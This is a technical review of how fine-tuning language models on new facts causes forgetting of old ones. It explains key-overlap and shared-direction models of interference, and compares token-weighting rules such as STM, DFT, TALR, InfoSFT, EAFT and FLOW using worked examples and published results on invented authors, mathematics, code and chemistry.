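A random label is at first much harder to predict than "Greece". A label with eight random hexadecimal digits would have an expected loss of at least 22 nats. Yet pairing codes with random labels did no more damage to known facts than pairing them with real countries. The labels repeat across facts, so the model would soon learn them and only have to choose the right one, which limits what the comparison shows about difficulty later in training. The result is still good evidence that very hard tokens can do little damage when they follow unfamiliar codes. Measuring the starting losses, and comparing names and codes with the same loss, would show how much difficulty adds to the effect of overlap.

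### How an update reaches an old fact

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of overlap with a simplified memory. Each name x has a key kₓ, which is the model's internal representation of it, and each answer y has an output vector u_y. The memory is a matrix W, the sum of one term for every stored fact:

W = Σ u_answer k_nameᵀ

To answer a question about x, the model multiplies W by the key kₓ and compares the result with each output vector u_y. The score of answer y is u_y · Wkₓ, and the model picks the answer with the highest score.

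A training step on a new fact with answer a adds

ΔW = η(u_a − ū)k_newᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This follows from the same p − q gradient as in the previous section. For an old name, the step changes the score of y by

η × u_y · (u_a − ū) × (k_new · k_old)

The old name appears only in the last factor of this expression, the overlap of the two keys. If the keys are perpendicular, the update does not change the old fact, however hard the new token is.

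Suppose Italy and Greece are the only possible answers, their output vectors are perpendicular, and these vectors and all the keys have length 1. For Milan, the model gives Italy a probability of 95 per cent, so the log-odds of Italy over Greece are ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94. The model now has to learn that Bergadena is in Greece, an answer it initially gives a probability of 10 per cent. Raising that probability to 90 per cent changes Bergadena's log-odds by 4.39.

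If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.8, Milan's log-odds change in the same direction by 0.8 × 4.39 = 3.52, falling from 2.94 to −0.57. The probability of Italy drops to 36 per cent, so the model now places Milan in Greece. Learning the same fact about a code whose overlap with Milan is 0.1 lowers the log-odds by only 0.44, which leaves Italy at 92 per cent. The new token's starting loss is 2.3 nats in both cases.

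The next table adds a harder new fact, for which Greece starts at a probability of 0.1 per cent (a loss of 6.9 nats). It shows the final probability that Milan is in Italy.

| Overlap with Milan | Greece starts at 10% | Greece starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 88% |

In this example, the damage to the old fact about Milan depends on the difficulty of the new fact multiplied by its overlap with the old one. The harder fact, about the code, needs about twice as much change as the easier one, about Bergadena, but most of that change would affect the Milan fact only if the overlap were large. The Bergadena fact does far more damage because it overlaps more with the Milan fact.

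The outcome also depends on how much probability the model gave the old answer at the start. If it had given Italy a probability of only 60 per cent, the log-odds would have started at 0.41, and even the easier fact about the code would have changed the answer to Greece. This fits the larger losses on partly known facts.

With many new facts, the pushes towards different countries partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that the typical size of what remains grows with the square root of

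S = number of new facts × average squared overlap

Learning a hundred times as many facts therefore produces pushes about ten times as large. An old fact is more likely to be forgotten when S or the learning rate is higher, and less likely when it starts with a larger lead over its nearest competitor.

The calculation assumes that keys stay fixed during training, but the representations moved in the experiments. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but the experiments reused the same countries many times. Kaplan and colleagues say that the calculation therefore predicts only which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting occurs.

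Even that prediction can fail if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. A million codes with a similarity of 0.45 give an S of about 200,000, while 10,000 invented names with a similarity of 0.71 give only about 5,000. The codes should then cause more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10.3. One possible reason is that almost all the model's representations share a direction, which raises every similarity. If the new answers are evenly spread over the countries, pushes along that direction would largely cancel, and later training steps would correct what remained. Forgetting would then depend mainly on the part of the overlap that is specific to places.

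### Erased or harder to recall

A model that places Milan in Greece may still store the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues leave open whether it does, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors may reflect weaker recall.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether a model's old knowledge survives when it learns new facts. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 steps. They then retrained copies of the model from different stages of training for a single pass on half of the old questions. Accuracy on the other half rose to nearly 100 per cent for the early copies and 96 per cent for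 the last one.

The retraining questions contained none of the tested answers, and the model could not have inferred one person's birthplace from another's, so it must have kept almost all the facts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it had lost task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to the old task.

That explanation fits Kaplan and colleagues' 15-point fall less well. Half of their training questions were about known facts and had the same format as the test, so training on the old task continued throughout. The facts the model lost had either eroded or become inaccessible in a way that this training did not repair.

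*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found a gap between producing answers and recognising them after fine-tuning on a specialised subject. The share of exact answers on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, fell from 65 to 44 per cent, while scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. However, the tests cover different facts, and a model that has partly forgotten a fact may still be able to pick the right answer from a list.

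*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model individual facts one after another by repeating a statement of each. When the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, the statement still kept about 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained in training. In 69 per cent of the failed answers, the model gave the newest fact instead. A model may remember the wording of a sentence without being able to use what it says, so the retained log-probability probably overstates how much usable knowledge remains.

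Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, distinguish temporary loss of access to old facts from their lasting erosion. They trained a small model on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B, whose attributes came from separate lists. For example, people in A might come from one set of towns and people in B from another. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose attributes all came from B's lists.

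Accuracy on group A fell to 12 per cent. It partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though training never returned to group A, and then slowly declined. At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers on A's lists for 86 per cent of the facts. It now tended to rank answers from B's lists above those from A's, but had mostly kept the order within A's. When the new people's attributes came from both groups' lists, accuracy on group A declined slowly, without a sudden collapse.

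Palit and colleagues account for this with a memory in which every key has a shared part and an individual part:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

The vector μ is the same for all facts, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys share. Any two keys overlap by about α, plus a small random amount. If all the new answers come from B's lists, the updates have a common component that shifts every old representation in the same direction. This hides the facts in A without changing much of what distinguishes them. The fact-specific parts of the keys carry smaller, varied changes, which accumulate and slowly erode particular facts.

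The shift reverses because of normalisation, which rescales each representation to a fixed length. While the model is still wrong about the new people, a large shared component helps because, after rescaling, it shrinks their misleading individual parts. Once the model has learned the new facts, those parts distinguish the people, so training reduces the shared component again. In the small model, subtracting the common part of the change in the scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

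A similar test on the open model OLMo 2 1B used 422 real facts. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 87 per cent of them correctly. The new facts were either about invented people with random attributes or about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. After 400 steps of fine-tuning, the researchers removed the strongest pattern, or singular direction, from the change in each weight matrix. This pattern made up about 15 per cent of the squared norm of a typical change.

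| New facts | Old facts, trained model (%) | Old facts, pattern removed (%) | New facts, trained model (%) | New facts, pattern removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect on the old facts. Removing the strongest pattern recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy with invented people and three-quarters with products, so most of the old facts that seemed lost were still in the model. But this also removed many of the new facts. When the model had learned 66 per cent of the product facts in ordinary training, it still answered 72 per cent of the old questions correctly, while the edited model answered 79 per cent. So some of the recovery came from retaining fewer new facts.

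When the new facts were about invented people, the model also recovered some old facts during ordinary training, but when they were about products, its recall of old facts kept declining. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's name hints at its manufacturer, as a car model hints at a carmaker, so the common shift keeps helping the model and training never undoes it. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

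They also chose new answers that did not share a first token with any of the old ones, which makes a common shift more likely. Kaplan and colleagues assigned real countries roughly evenly to their invented places, so by Palit and colleagues' reasoning most of the common shift should have cancelled out. The real names' representations also moved relative to one another, not just together. Both observations suggest that much of the 39-point loss was erosion of individual facts. A more direct test would be to retrain the model on half of the lost facts and test it on the rest, as Zheng and colleagues did.

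## How masking and down-weighting rules treat hard tokens

A developer without the old training data cannot easily tell which old facts are at risk, but can change how much each new token counts in training. *PriFT* (2026) sets out several rules for doing so in a common form:

loss = −Σ wₜ ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability the model gives to correct token t, and wₜ is that token's weight. SFT gives every token a weight of 1. The gradient calculation holds the weights constant, so a weight of 0.1 reduces a token's gradient to a tenth of its size.

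### Weights fixed before training

Wu, Tam and colleagues used a masking rule called selective token masking (STM) in their Python and mathematics experiments. The original model reads the training texts once, and every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4) gets a weight of 0, while all others keep a weight of 1. The mask stays fixed throughout training. A masked token remains in the input, so the model still reads it when predicting later tokens, but the model isn't trained to produce it.

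This threshold is far below the 4.6 nats used in earlier examples. All three pieces of "dereitos" exceed it, so STM masks the whole word.

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, weight whole training examples instead of tokens. Their rule is called FLOW:

w = e^(−ℓ/τ)

ℓ is the example's loss under the original model, and τ is usually the median of these losses. An example with half the median loss gets a weight of 0.61, one at the median gets 0.37, and one with three times the median gets 0.05. The formula is a compromise between two aims: to favour examples with low loss, which should keep the model close to its starting point, and to avoid relying on only a few of them.

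### Weights that follow the current probability

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) sets w = p, using the model's probability at the current step. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive this weight by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. Suppose the model samples a token and receives a reward r if it matches the training text. The model samples the matching token with probability p, so the average update is p × r × ∇ln p. SFT's update is ∇ln p, which corresponds to a reward of 1/p, or 1,000 for a token with a probability of 0.001. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that such rewards make gradients excessively large and cause overfitting to rare tokens. Multiplying the loss by p makes the reward 1 for every token.

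The argument is weaker than it sounds, because the model would get the reward of 1,000 only about once in a thousand draws. The large reward and the low probability cancel, and SFT's gradient with respect to the scores never exceeds √2, as an earlier section showed. The main support for DFT is therefore its results.

Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR) uses a power of p. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

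w = max(p^(1/τ), 0.01)

At each step, τ is the median of the average losses of the sequences in the batch. If that median is 1 nat, TALR is the same as DFT except for the minimum weight of 0.01. A batch of hard text has a larger τ, which makes the suppression milder. As the model learns the easier tokens, τ falls, so a hard token that has not improved gets less weight than it had at the start. The formula gives hard tokens less weight than easy ones, although Diao and colleagues describe TALR as concentrating on hard tokens.

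Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, try to avoid neglecting everything the model finds unlikely. They ask which update brings the model closest to an expert's distribution of answers for a given divergence from the original model. If the expert gives a token the probability p*, the best update raises the model's log-odds for it by logit(p*) − logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The model then gives the token the same probability as the expert does. Since p* is unknown, they replace it with 0.93, which is close to the average probability that models gave to the tokens of their own correct answers:

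w = p × max(0, logit(0.93) − logit(p))

The weight peaks at a probability of about 0.57 and is zero above 0.93, where the model needs no more practice.

For a token with a probability of 0.001, the second factor is 9.5, the rise in log-odds needed to bring the probability to 0.93. The first factor then cuts the weight to 0.009. This factor comes from converting the best update into an ordinary gradient, not from calculating the update itself. As a result, the rule hardly trains the token, even though the ideal step would in theory teach it completely.

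### Weighting by entropy

The method that Diao and colleagues propose, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), uses the entropy of the model's prediction as the weight:

w = H₂₀ ÷ ln 20

H₂₀ is the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens, with a maximum of ln 20, about 3.0. Using 20 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary saves memory, and H₂₀ correlates at 0.999 with the full entropy. EAFT gives little weight to confident conflicts, where the model strongly favours a wrong token, and more weight to tokens the model is uncertain about.

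The table shows the weight each rule gives to tokens of different probabilities. EAFT has two rows because its weight depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over other tokens.

| Rule | p = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| STM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DFT | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| TALR, τ = 2 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
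| TALR, τ = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| InfoSFT | 0.35 | 1.29 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.009 |
| EAFT, rest on one wrong token | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| EAFT, rest spread evenly over 19 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

p is the current probability, except for STM, where it is the probability before training. The ratios within a row matter more than the differences between rows, because a higher learning rate can make up for a rule that gives every token a low weight. FLOW is missing because its weight depends on the whole example.

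### The low-probability trap

When a token's weight rises with its current probability, a hard token can remain at low probability during training. If the token starts with a probability of 0.001, DFT gives it almost no weight, so training barely raises its probability and its weight stays low.

A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose each step raises only the correct token's score, by an amount proportional to w × (1 − p), and every rule uses the same learning rate. The table shows how many steps each rule needs to bring the token to a probability of 0.5, as a multiple of the steps SFT needs.

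| Starting probability | InfoSFT | TALR, τ = 1 | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 15 | 43 | 128 |

Under DFT, a token with probability 0.5 gets an update about 250 times as large as one with probability 0.001. Raising the learning rate would not remove this imbalance, because it would also enlarge the updates for easy tokens. A token's probability rises from 0.001 sooner under TALR than under DFT because TALR sets a minimum weight.

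Training on other tokens in similar contexts can also lower a trapped token's probability. Wu, Zhou and colleagues compared token probabilities on the training set before and after fine-tuning. SFT raised them fairly uniformly, though mainly among the least probable tokens. DFT raised some and lowered others, so more tokens ended up with very high or very low probabilities. Those with the lowest were generally punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", which a model can miss without getting a mathematics problem wrong.

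Sabbaghi and colleagues found a case where the trapped tokens mattered. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which use special markers to separate the reasoning from the answer. The original model gave those markers a low probability, and it failed to learn the format with both DFT and InfoSFT.

| Training | AMC (%) | AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
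| None | 43.7 | 16.3 |
| SFT, two passes | 52.4 | 20.0 |
| DFT, two passes | 38.1 | 8.8 |
| InfoSFT, two passes | 47.5 | 13.8 |
| SFT, then DFT | 33.6 | 12.5 |
| SFT, then InfoSFT | 50.9 | 20.8 |

One pass of SFT made the markers likely enough for InfoSFT to work with in the second pass. On problems from two American mathematics competitions, the combination matched two passes of SFT for AIME, which has only 30 problems, and was slightly worse for AMC. But if a developer used this sequence to teach a model new names, nothing would protect against forgetting during the first pass, when the model learns the hardest tokens.

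Fixed weights, by contrast, do not change as the model learns. Under STM, a token that starts with a probability of 0.39 is never trained on directly, even if learning from other tokens later raises its probability to 0.8. A token that starts at 0.41 gets full weight until the end. In the earlier Galician example, STM would mask even the later, easier occurrences of "e", which had a probability of 0.2, so the model could not learn the word from them. FLOW's fixed weights never reach zero, so a hard example keeps a small weight throughout training.

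### Results on mathematics and code

STM's clearest success is on MBPP, the set of Python problems, where it cut Gemma 2 2B's forgetting from 38 per cent to about zero. On the target task, the model solved 51.1 per cent of the test problems before training, 40.0 per cent after SFT and 51.1 per cent after STM.

However, leaving Gemma untrained would have given the same MBPP score with no forgetting, so this result shows that STM prevents harm but not that it teaches anything. Other runs do show learning on MATH, a set of competition problems. With STM, Gemma's score rose from 28.1 to 30.3 per cent and Llama 3 8B's rose from 31.4 to 33.4. With SFT, their scores fell to 21.7 and 25.8 per cent.

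SFT looked particularly bad in these experiments because the learning rate was too high for it. At the lowest rate that Wu, Tam and colleagues tried, SFT improved Llama 3 8B's MBPP score by 1.3 per cent and STM improved it by 2.2 per cent, a difference of about two problems out of 378. SFT still caused slight forgetting at that rate, while STM improved performance on other tasks by 1.4 per cent.

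STM did not always prevent performance on the target task from falling either. When Wu, Tam and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA, its MBPP score fell by 28 per cent with SFT and by 9 per cent with STM.

Diao and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training three models on 19,000 mathematics problems with correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Each cell in the table gives the average score on three mathematics tests, followed by the change on three general tests.

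| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.3 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| SFT | 69.4 / −4.6 | 66.5 / −3.2 | 40.1 / −6.0 |
| FLOW | 69.2 / −2.0 | 65.4 / −2.4 | 40.4 / −5.2 |
| DFT | 63.5 / −3.0 | 55.3 / −4.1 | 36.4 / −8.4 |
| TALR | 64.4 / −4.9 | 59.5 / −4.9 | 40.0 / −5.1 |
| EAFT | 69.3 / −1.0 | 65.5 / −1.1 | 39.4 / −3.9 |

EAFT scored within about a point of SFT in mathematics and caused less forgetting with every model. Two of the three mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, so a one-point difference in the average is about one problem on one of those tests. Diao and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report by its average score over all the tests, including those that measure forgetting. This could inflate the reported scores, though they selected SFT checkpoints the same way.

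Models trained with DFT and TALR mostly learned less than those trained with SFT, and did not reliably forget less. Suppressing hard tokens is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, even on mathematics. FLOW did better here and in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments. After training on mathematics, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.8 per cent lower on GSM8K, the set of school problems, with FLOW than with SFT, but kept 5.4 per cent more accuracy on earlier tasks.

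Wu, Zhou and colleagues, who introduced DFT, report much better results. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 problems, its average score over five mathematics tests rose from 15.9 to 18.0 per cent with SFT and to 31.6 with DFT. On the HumanEval programming test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell from 62.2 to 54.9 per cent with SFT but rose to 67.7 with DFT. These experiments measured how well the models learned the target skill but did not measure how much they forgot.

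Part of DFT's advantage in mathematics comes from how the models produced their answers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues sampled tokens according to the model's probabilities, which lowers the scores of models that spread their probability widely. Multiplying ∇ln p by p gives ∇p, so DFT raises the probability itself instead of its logarithm. If 60 per cent of the training texts continue a passage with one word and 40 per cent with another, SFT moves the model towards probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while DFT moves the probability of the more common word towards 1. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that the entropy of the DFT model's output fell almost to zero.

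When the models always took the most probable token, SFT scored higher than DFT on a set of 500 MATH problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (61.6 to 59.2 per cent) and Llama-3.1-8B (24.0 to 15.5). DFT scored higher than SFT with Qwen2.5-Math-7B (65.4 to 53.4). InfoSFT scored highest with all three models, at 66.2, 27.8 and 69.7 per cent. When a model was trained to use software tools, SFT reached higher scores on the new task, but InfoSFT balanced learning and forgetting better across a range of learning rates.

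### Why these tasks suit suppression

Mathematics and programming solutions contain many hard tokens that a model does not need to learn. In an example from Wu, Tam and colleagues, the human solution calls the roots of an equation a and b, while Llama 3 8B calls them r₁ and r₂. The letter a is a hard token for the model, but masking it does not change the mathematics. The solution to most problems can be written in many ways, and a model that already knows one of them gains little from copying another.

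STM masks some tokens for reasons other than wording. In the MATH data, the masked tokens included numbers and mathematical symbols, yet the scores still rose. The masked numbers stayed in the input, so the model could still learn from the steps that followed. It could also already calculate many such numbers itself, but it cannot calculate a masked birthplace.

The size of the gain from SFT also indicates how much a model had to learn. In Diao and colleagues' comparison, SFT added only 1.1 points to Qwen3-4B's mathematics average, so a rule could suppress a lot without losing much. Qwen2.5-32B gained 22.7 points with SFT and 21.7 with EAFT, which shows that entropy weighting can preserve a large improvement in a skill. The results are less informative about facts. In the medical experiment, the average score rose from 72.6 per cent to 73.6 with SFT and 73.7 with EAFT, a gain too small to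 support Diao and colleagues' suggestion that EAFT can inject specific medical knowledge.

Some confident conflicts were useful even on mathematics. Masking the 15 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy prevented forgetting but left Qwen3-4B's mathematics average at 65.6, below the 68.3 it scored before fine-tuning. Diao and colleagues conclude that these tokens carry essential information about the new task, so EAFT lowers their weight instead of removing them.

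### Sparing new knowledge

In the sentence about Tobin Halvorsby, four tokens carry most of the new information: "Tob", "Halv", "by" and "Par". With the probabilities from the earlier example, and measuring each token's push as w × (1 − p), they account for the following shares of the sentence's total push at the start of training:

| Rule | Share of the four hard tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 60 |
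| TALR, τ = 2.7 | 17 |
| InfoSFT | 3 |
| DFT | 1 |
| STM | 0 |

TALR's τ is set here to the sentence's average token loss, 2.7, assuming the rest of the batch is equally hard. STM would train the model to produce "amaribo" after "Par" but not to produce "Par" itself.

The weight FLOW gives an example depends on the rest of the dataset. If the median example has an average token loss of 1 nat, the whole Halvorsby sentence, including its easy words, gets about a fifth of the median example's weight. But if every example introduces an unknown author and is about equally hard, all the weights are about 0.37. AdamW largely cancels a change that scales every gradient equally, so FLOW then behaves much like SFT. This may be why FLOW learned more new facts in Prashant and colleagues' experiments than the token-level rules.

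These rules treat the four causes of hard tokens alike, but EAFT can distinguish some of them. In the next table, a confident model assigns a probability of 0.98 to its top token and 0.001 to each of twenty others, while an uncertain model assigns 0.001 to each of a thousand tokens. The correct token has a probability of 0.001 in every row.

| Hard token | What the model expects | EAFT weight | Worth learning? |
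|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of an unknown author | No particular town | 1 | Yes |
| The same, but the name suggests a town | That town | 0.05 | Yes |
| Name of a new minister | The previous minister | 0.05 | Yes |
| Galician "e" | Spanish "y" | 0.05 | Yes |
| "truncated", for a football | "ball" | 0.05 | Perhaps |
| Wrong birthplace for Dante | Florence | 0.05 | No |
| Wrong birthplace for an unknown author | No particular town | 1 | No |

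EAFT therefore avoids down-weighting a new fact only if the model is uncertain about it, and often the model is not. The ending of "Halvorsby" gets a weight of only 0.19 because the model confidently predicts "Halvorsen". The small model that Zucchet and colleagues studied commonly made confident wrong predictions about new people, and many of the confident conflicts in Diao and colleagues' own data were also names.

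Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT would hinder the correction of outdated facts, because the model is confident of the old answer. They also warn that it preserves errors the model already makes confidently. Elsewhere, they present a similar effect as an advantage. If the model becomes overconfident about a false statement during training, EAFT lowers the weight of the token concerned. But if the training text is correct, learning that token would fix the mistake.

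The same measurement of difficulty can also support the opposite policy. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) trains a specialised teacher model with a rule that gives more weight to tokens the original model finds hard, on the grounds that facts about the subject are concentrated there:

w = (1 − α) + α × (token loss ÷ average token loss in the response)

With α at 0.5, "Par" gets a weight of about 1.7 and the final "ibo" about 0.5. Whether to raise or lower the weight of hard tokens depends on what the developer believes those tokens contain in the dataset, which the developer can't tell from the loss alone.

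### Selection by a reference model

A second model can supply some of the missing information. Wu, Tam and colleagues discuss two earlier methods that use one, from *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (2024) and *Prioritized Training on Points That Are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (2022). These methods look for hard but learnable tokens, meaning those a model does better on after suitable training. They require a reference model trained on high-quality data, and Wu, Tam and colleagues consider the resources needed to prepare one a drawback.

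Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting*, apply the idea to fine-tuning. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on a sample of the data and score every token in the training set by how much its loss falls:

score = loss under the original model − loss under the reference model

The researchers train normally on the 70 to 80 per cent of tokens with the highest scores. For the rest, they reverse the sign of the loss, so that training makes those tokens less likely, and they strengthen this effect as training goes on. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average score on five tests was 8.3 per cent higher than with SFT on all tokens. About half of that gain came from selecting tokens and the rest from training against the rejected ones. The obvious cut-off, a score of zero, gave worse results. The researchers say more robust ways to identify useful tokens are still needed.

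How this method treats new knowledge depends on the reference model's training sample. If the sample contains other Galician texts, the reference model will predict "e" and the ending "-ade" better everywhere, so the method will keep those tokens. But if the sample contains no text about Halvorsby, there is no reason for the loss on his birthplace to fall, and the method may reject "Par" and train the model not to produce it. If the sample does contain his biography, the loss falls whether the birthplace is right or wrong, because a model can memorise an error as easily as a fact.

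Wu, Tam and colleagues tried a related rule that keeps only the tokens whose perplexity falls during fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the full MATH data, the rule excluded 39 per cent of the tokens. A model trained on the remaining tokens scored 22.5 per cent on MATH, below the original model's 28.1. On GSM8K it scored 1.1 per cent, compared with 58.5 for the original model and 19.0 after SFT. The rule keeps hard tokens that the model can learn, which STM would remove, so the result is consistent with the view that fitting hard tokens caused much of the damage. However, they did not train the reference model on specially selected data, so this was not a full test of the earlier methods.

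They also used the larger Gemma 2 9B to choose the mask for the 2B model. In principle, this could avoid masking facts that only the larger model has learned. On MBPP, the larger model's mask led to losses of 7.3 per cent on the target task and 3.8 per cent on other tasks, while the 2B model's own mask led to almost none.

A reference model could keep Halvorsby's real birthplace and reject a false one only if it had learned the fact from a reliable source. A developer who has that source could use it to correct the training data, but the model being fine-tuned would still have to learn "Par".

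## What suppression costs on the target task

A model that never trains on "Par" should not learn that Tobin Halvorsby was born in Paramaribo. In general terms, the argument that suppression prevents learning has four premises:

1. The developer wants to teach information that the model lacks.
2. In the training text, that information sits mainly in hard tokens.
3. The other tokens do not supply it.
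4. The suppression rule gives hard tokens too little weight for the model to learn them.

If all four are true, the rule prevents learning as well as forgetting. But any of them can be false, and several are false for mathematics. The models that Wu, Tam and colleagues trained could already solve many of the problems, and their MATH scores rose even though selective token masking (STM) left more than a fifth of the tokens out of the loss. Sabbaghi and colleagues warn that filtering or down-weighting unlikely text tends to hold back the behaviour that fine-tuning is meant to introduce, but they tested skills such as mathematics and coding, not new facts.

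### Learning about invented authors

Prashant and colleagues compared the suppression rules with ordinary SFT on three tasks that their models did poorly at: facts about the invented authors, undergraduate chemistry and Galician. They tuned the learning rate and batch size, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score on the target task, regardless of forgetting. This gave the models trained with suppression rules a fair chance to learn the task.

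The table gives the results for the invented authors. "Gain kept" is the rule's improvement over the original model as a percentage of SFT's improvement. "Old tests" is the mean change in points on the four general tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts (%) | Gain kept (%) | Old tests | Llama-3-8B, new facts (%) | Gain kept (%) | Old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | – | – | 52.8 | – | – |
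| SFT | 83.5 | 100 | −9.6 | 83.3 | 100 | −9.0 |
| STM | 53.8 | 1 | +0.6 | 50.8 | −7 | −3.4 |
| DFT | 55.8 | 8 | −1.1 | 58.8 | 20 | −4.2 |
| TALR | 62.5 | 30 | −2.5 | 63.3 | 34 | −4.8 |
| FLOW | 77.5 | 80 | −8.0 | 76.0 | 76 | −12.2 |
| SFT, low learning rate | 65.8 | 41 | −1.5 | 69.5 | 55 | −1.4 |

The test has 400 questions, so a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Neither model therefore learned anything measurable with STM, and DFT's small gain with Qwen3-4B could be due to chance.

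The token-level rules that give hard tokens more weight keep more of the gain. The four hard tokens in the Halvorsby sentence supplied 0 per cent of the push under STM, 1 per cent under DFT, 17 per cent under TALR and 60 per cent under SFT. With Qwen3-4B, STM kept 1 per cent of SFT's gain, DFT 8 per cent and TALR 30 per cent. FLOW's results are closer to SFT's, probably because every example here is about an unknown author and so gets a similar weight.

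STM caused no forgetting in Qwen3-4B, but leaving the model untrained would have had the same effect. With Llama-3-8B, STM was worse than no training, because the model learned no new facts and lost 12.3 points on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

Both models also learned more new facts and forgot less with SFT at a low learning rate than with TALR. The comparison somewhat favours the low rate, since Prashant and colleagues chose it to keep forgetting below two points on their validation tests. Still, a developer who can accept a model that learns only half of the new facts doesn't need a token-weighting rule to get that result.

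### Where the new facts were

The models could not have known the facts about the invented authors, but they could sometimes guess them. According to *TOFU*, GPT-4 chose each author's name to suit a given birthplace, gender and year of birth, so the name is a clue to the birthplace. In a first draft of the dataset, GPT-4 put most birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled the book titles with words such as "echoes" and "whispers". To make such details less predictable, the dataset's creators specified many of them for the final version.

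The wrong options also provide clues. GPT-4 wrote five for each question by changing the facts in the correct answer but keeping its wording, and some may be less plausible than the truth. If the test used all five, random guessing would score 17 per cent, yet both models scored about 53 per cent before training. The score after training therefore overstates what a model has learned, so the gain over the original score is the better measure.

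STM's failure is evidence that the new information was in the hard tokens and the easier ones did not supply it. Each author had 20 questions, so a fact might have appeared more than once. Yet the models showed no measurable gain, even though they trained on all the easier tokens and still had the masked ones in their input.

Raising STM's perplexity threshold above 2.5, which returns some of the hard tokens to the loss, improved accuracy on the new facts but brought forgetting back to about the level of SFT. Prashant and colleagues give no figures for these runs, so a threshold in between might still offer a better compromise than either extreme. But the result suggests that many of the tokens that helped the model learn the new facts also caused the forgetting.

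A stricter test would mask the same number of tokens at random, as Wu, Tam and colleagues did with the Python problems. If random masking preserved most of the learning, the reduced learning under STM would have to come from which tokens it masks, not how many.

Recognising the right answer in a list is usually easier than producing it, so STM's poor result on this multiple-choice test probably means the model learned very little. But the models trained with TALR or FLOW may recognise more facts than they could recall without options. Suppression could therefore reduce accuracy more than the table suggests when someone asks a chatbot an open question.

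### Chemistry and Galician

The same rules cost much less on the other two tasks. The chemistry data consists of multiple-choice questions with solutions written by GPT-4o:

| Method | Qwen3-4B, correct (%) | Gain kept (%) | Old tests | Llama-3-8B, correct (%) | Gain kept (%) | Old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.2 | – | – | 38.3 | – | – |
| SFT | 62.5 | 100 | −10.9 | 55.8 | 100 | −9.6 |
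| STM | 49.2 | 60 | +0.4 | 55.0 | 95 | −0.8 |
| DFT | 46.7 | 53 | −2.0 | 49.2 | 62 | −9.7 |
| TALR | 48.3 | 57 | +0.1 | 54.2 | 91 | −5.1 |
| FLOW | 58.3 | 87 | −6.6 | 50.8 | 71 | −10.2 |

With Llama-3-8B, STM kept nearly all the gain and avoided nearly all the forgetting. The scores are all consistent with a test of 120 questions. If that was the test's length, STM answered one fewer question correctly than SFT with Llama-3-8B and 16 fewer with Qwen3-4B.

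Suppression probably hurt performance less here because the test questions were not in the training data. An isolated fact memorised from one training question would rarely help with another. The scores must have improved because the model learned something that recurs across questions, such as a method of working or the expected form of an answer. The model can learn a recurring method from many different tokens, some of them easy, whereas the author test requires facts that have to come from the training text itself.

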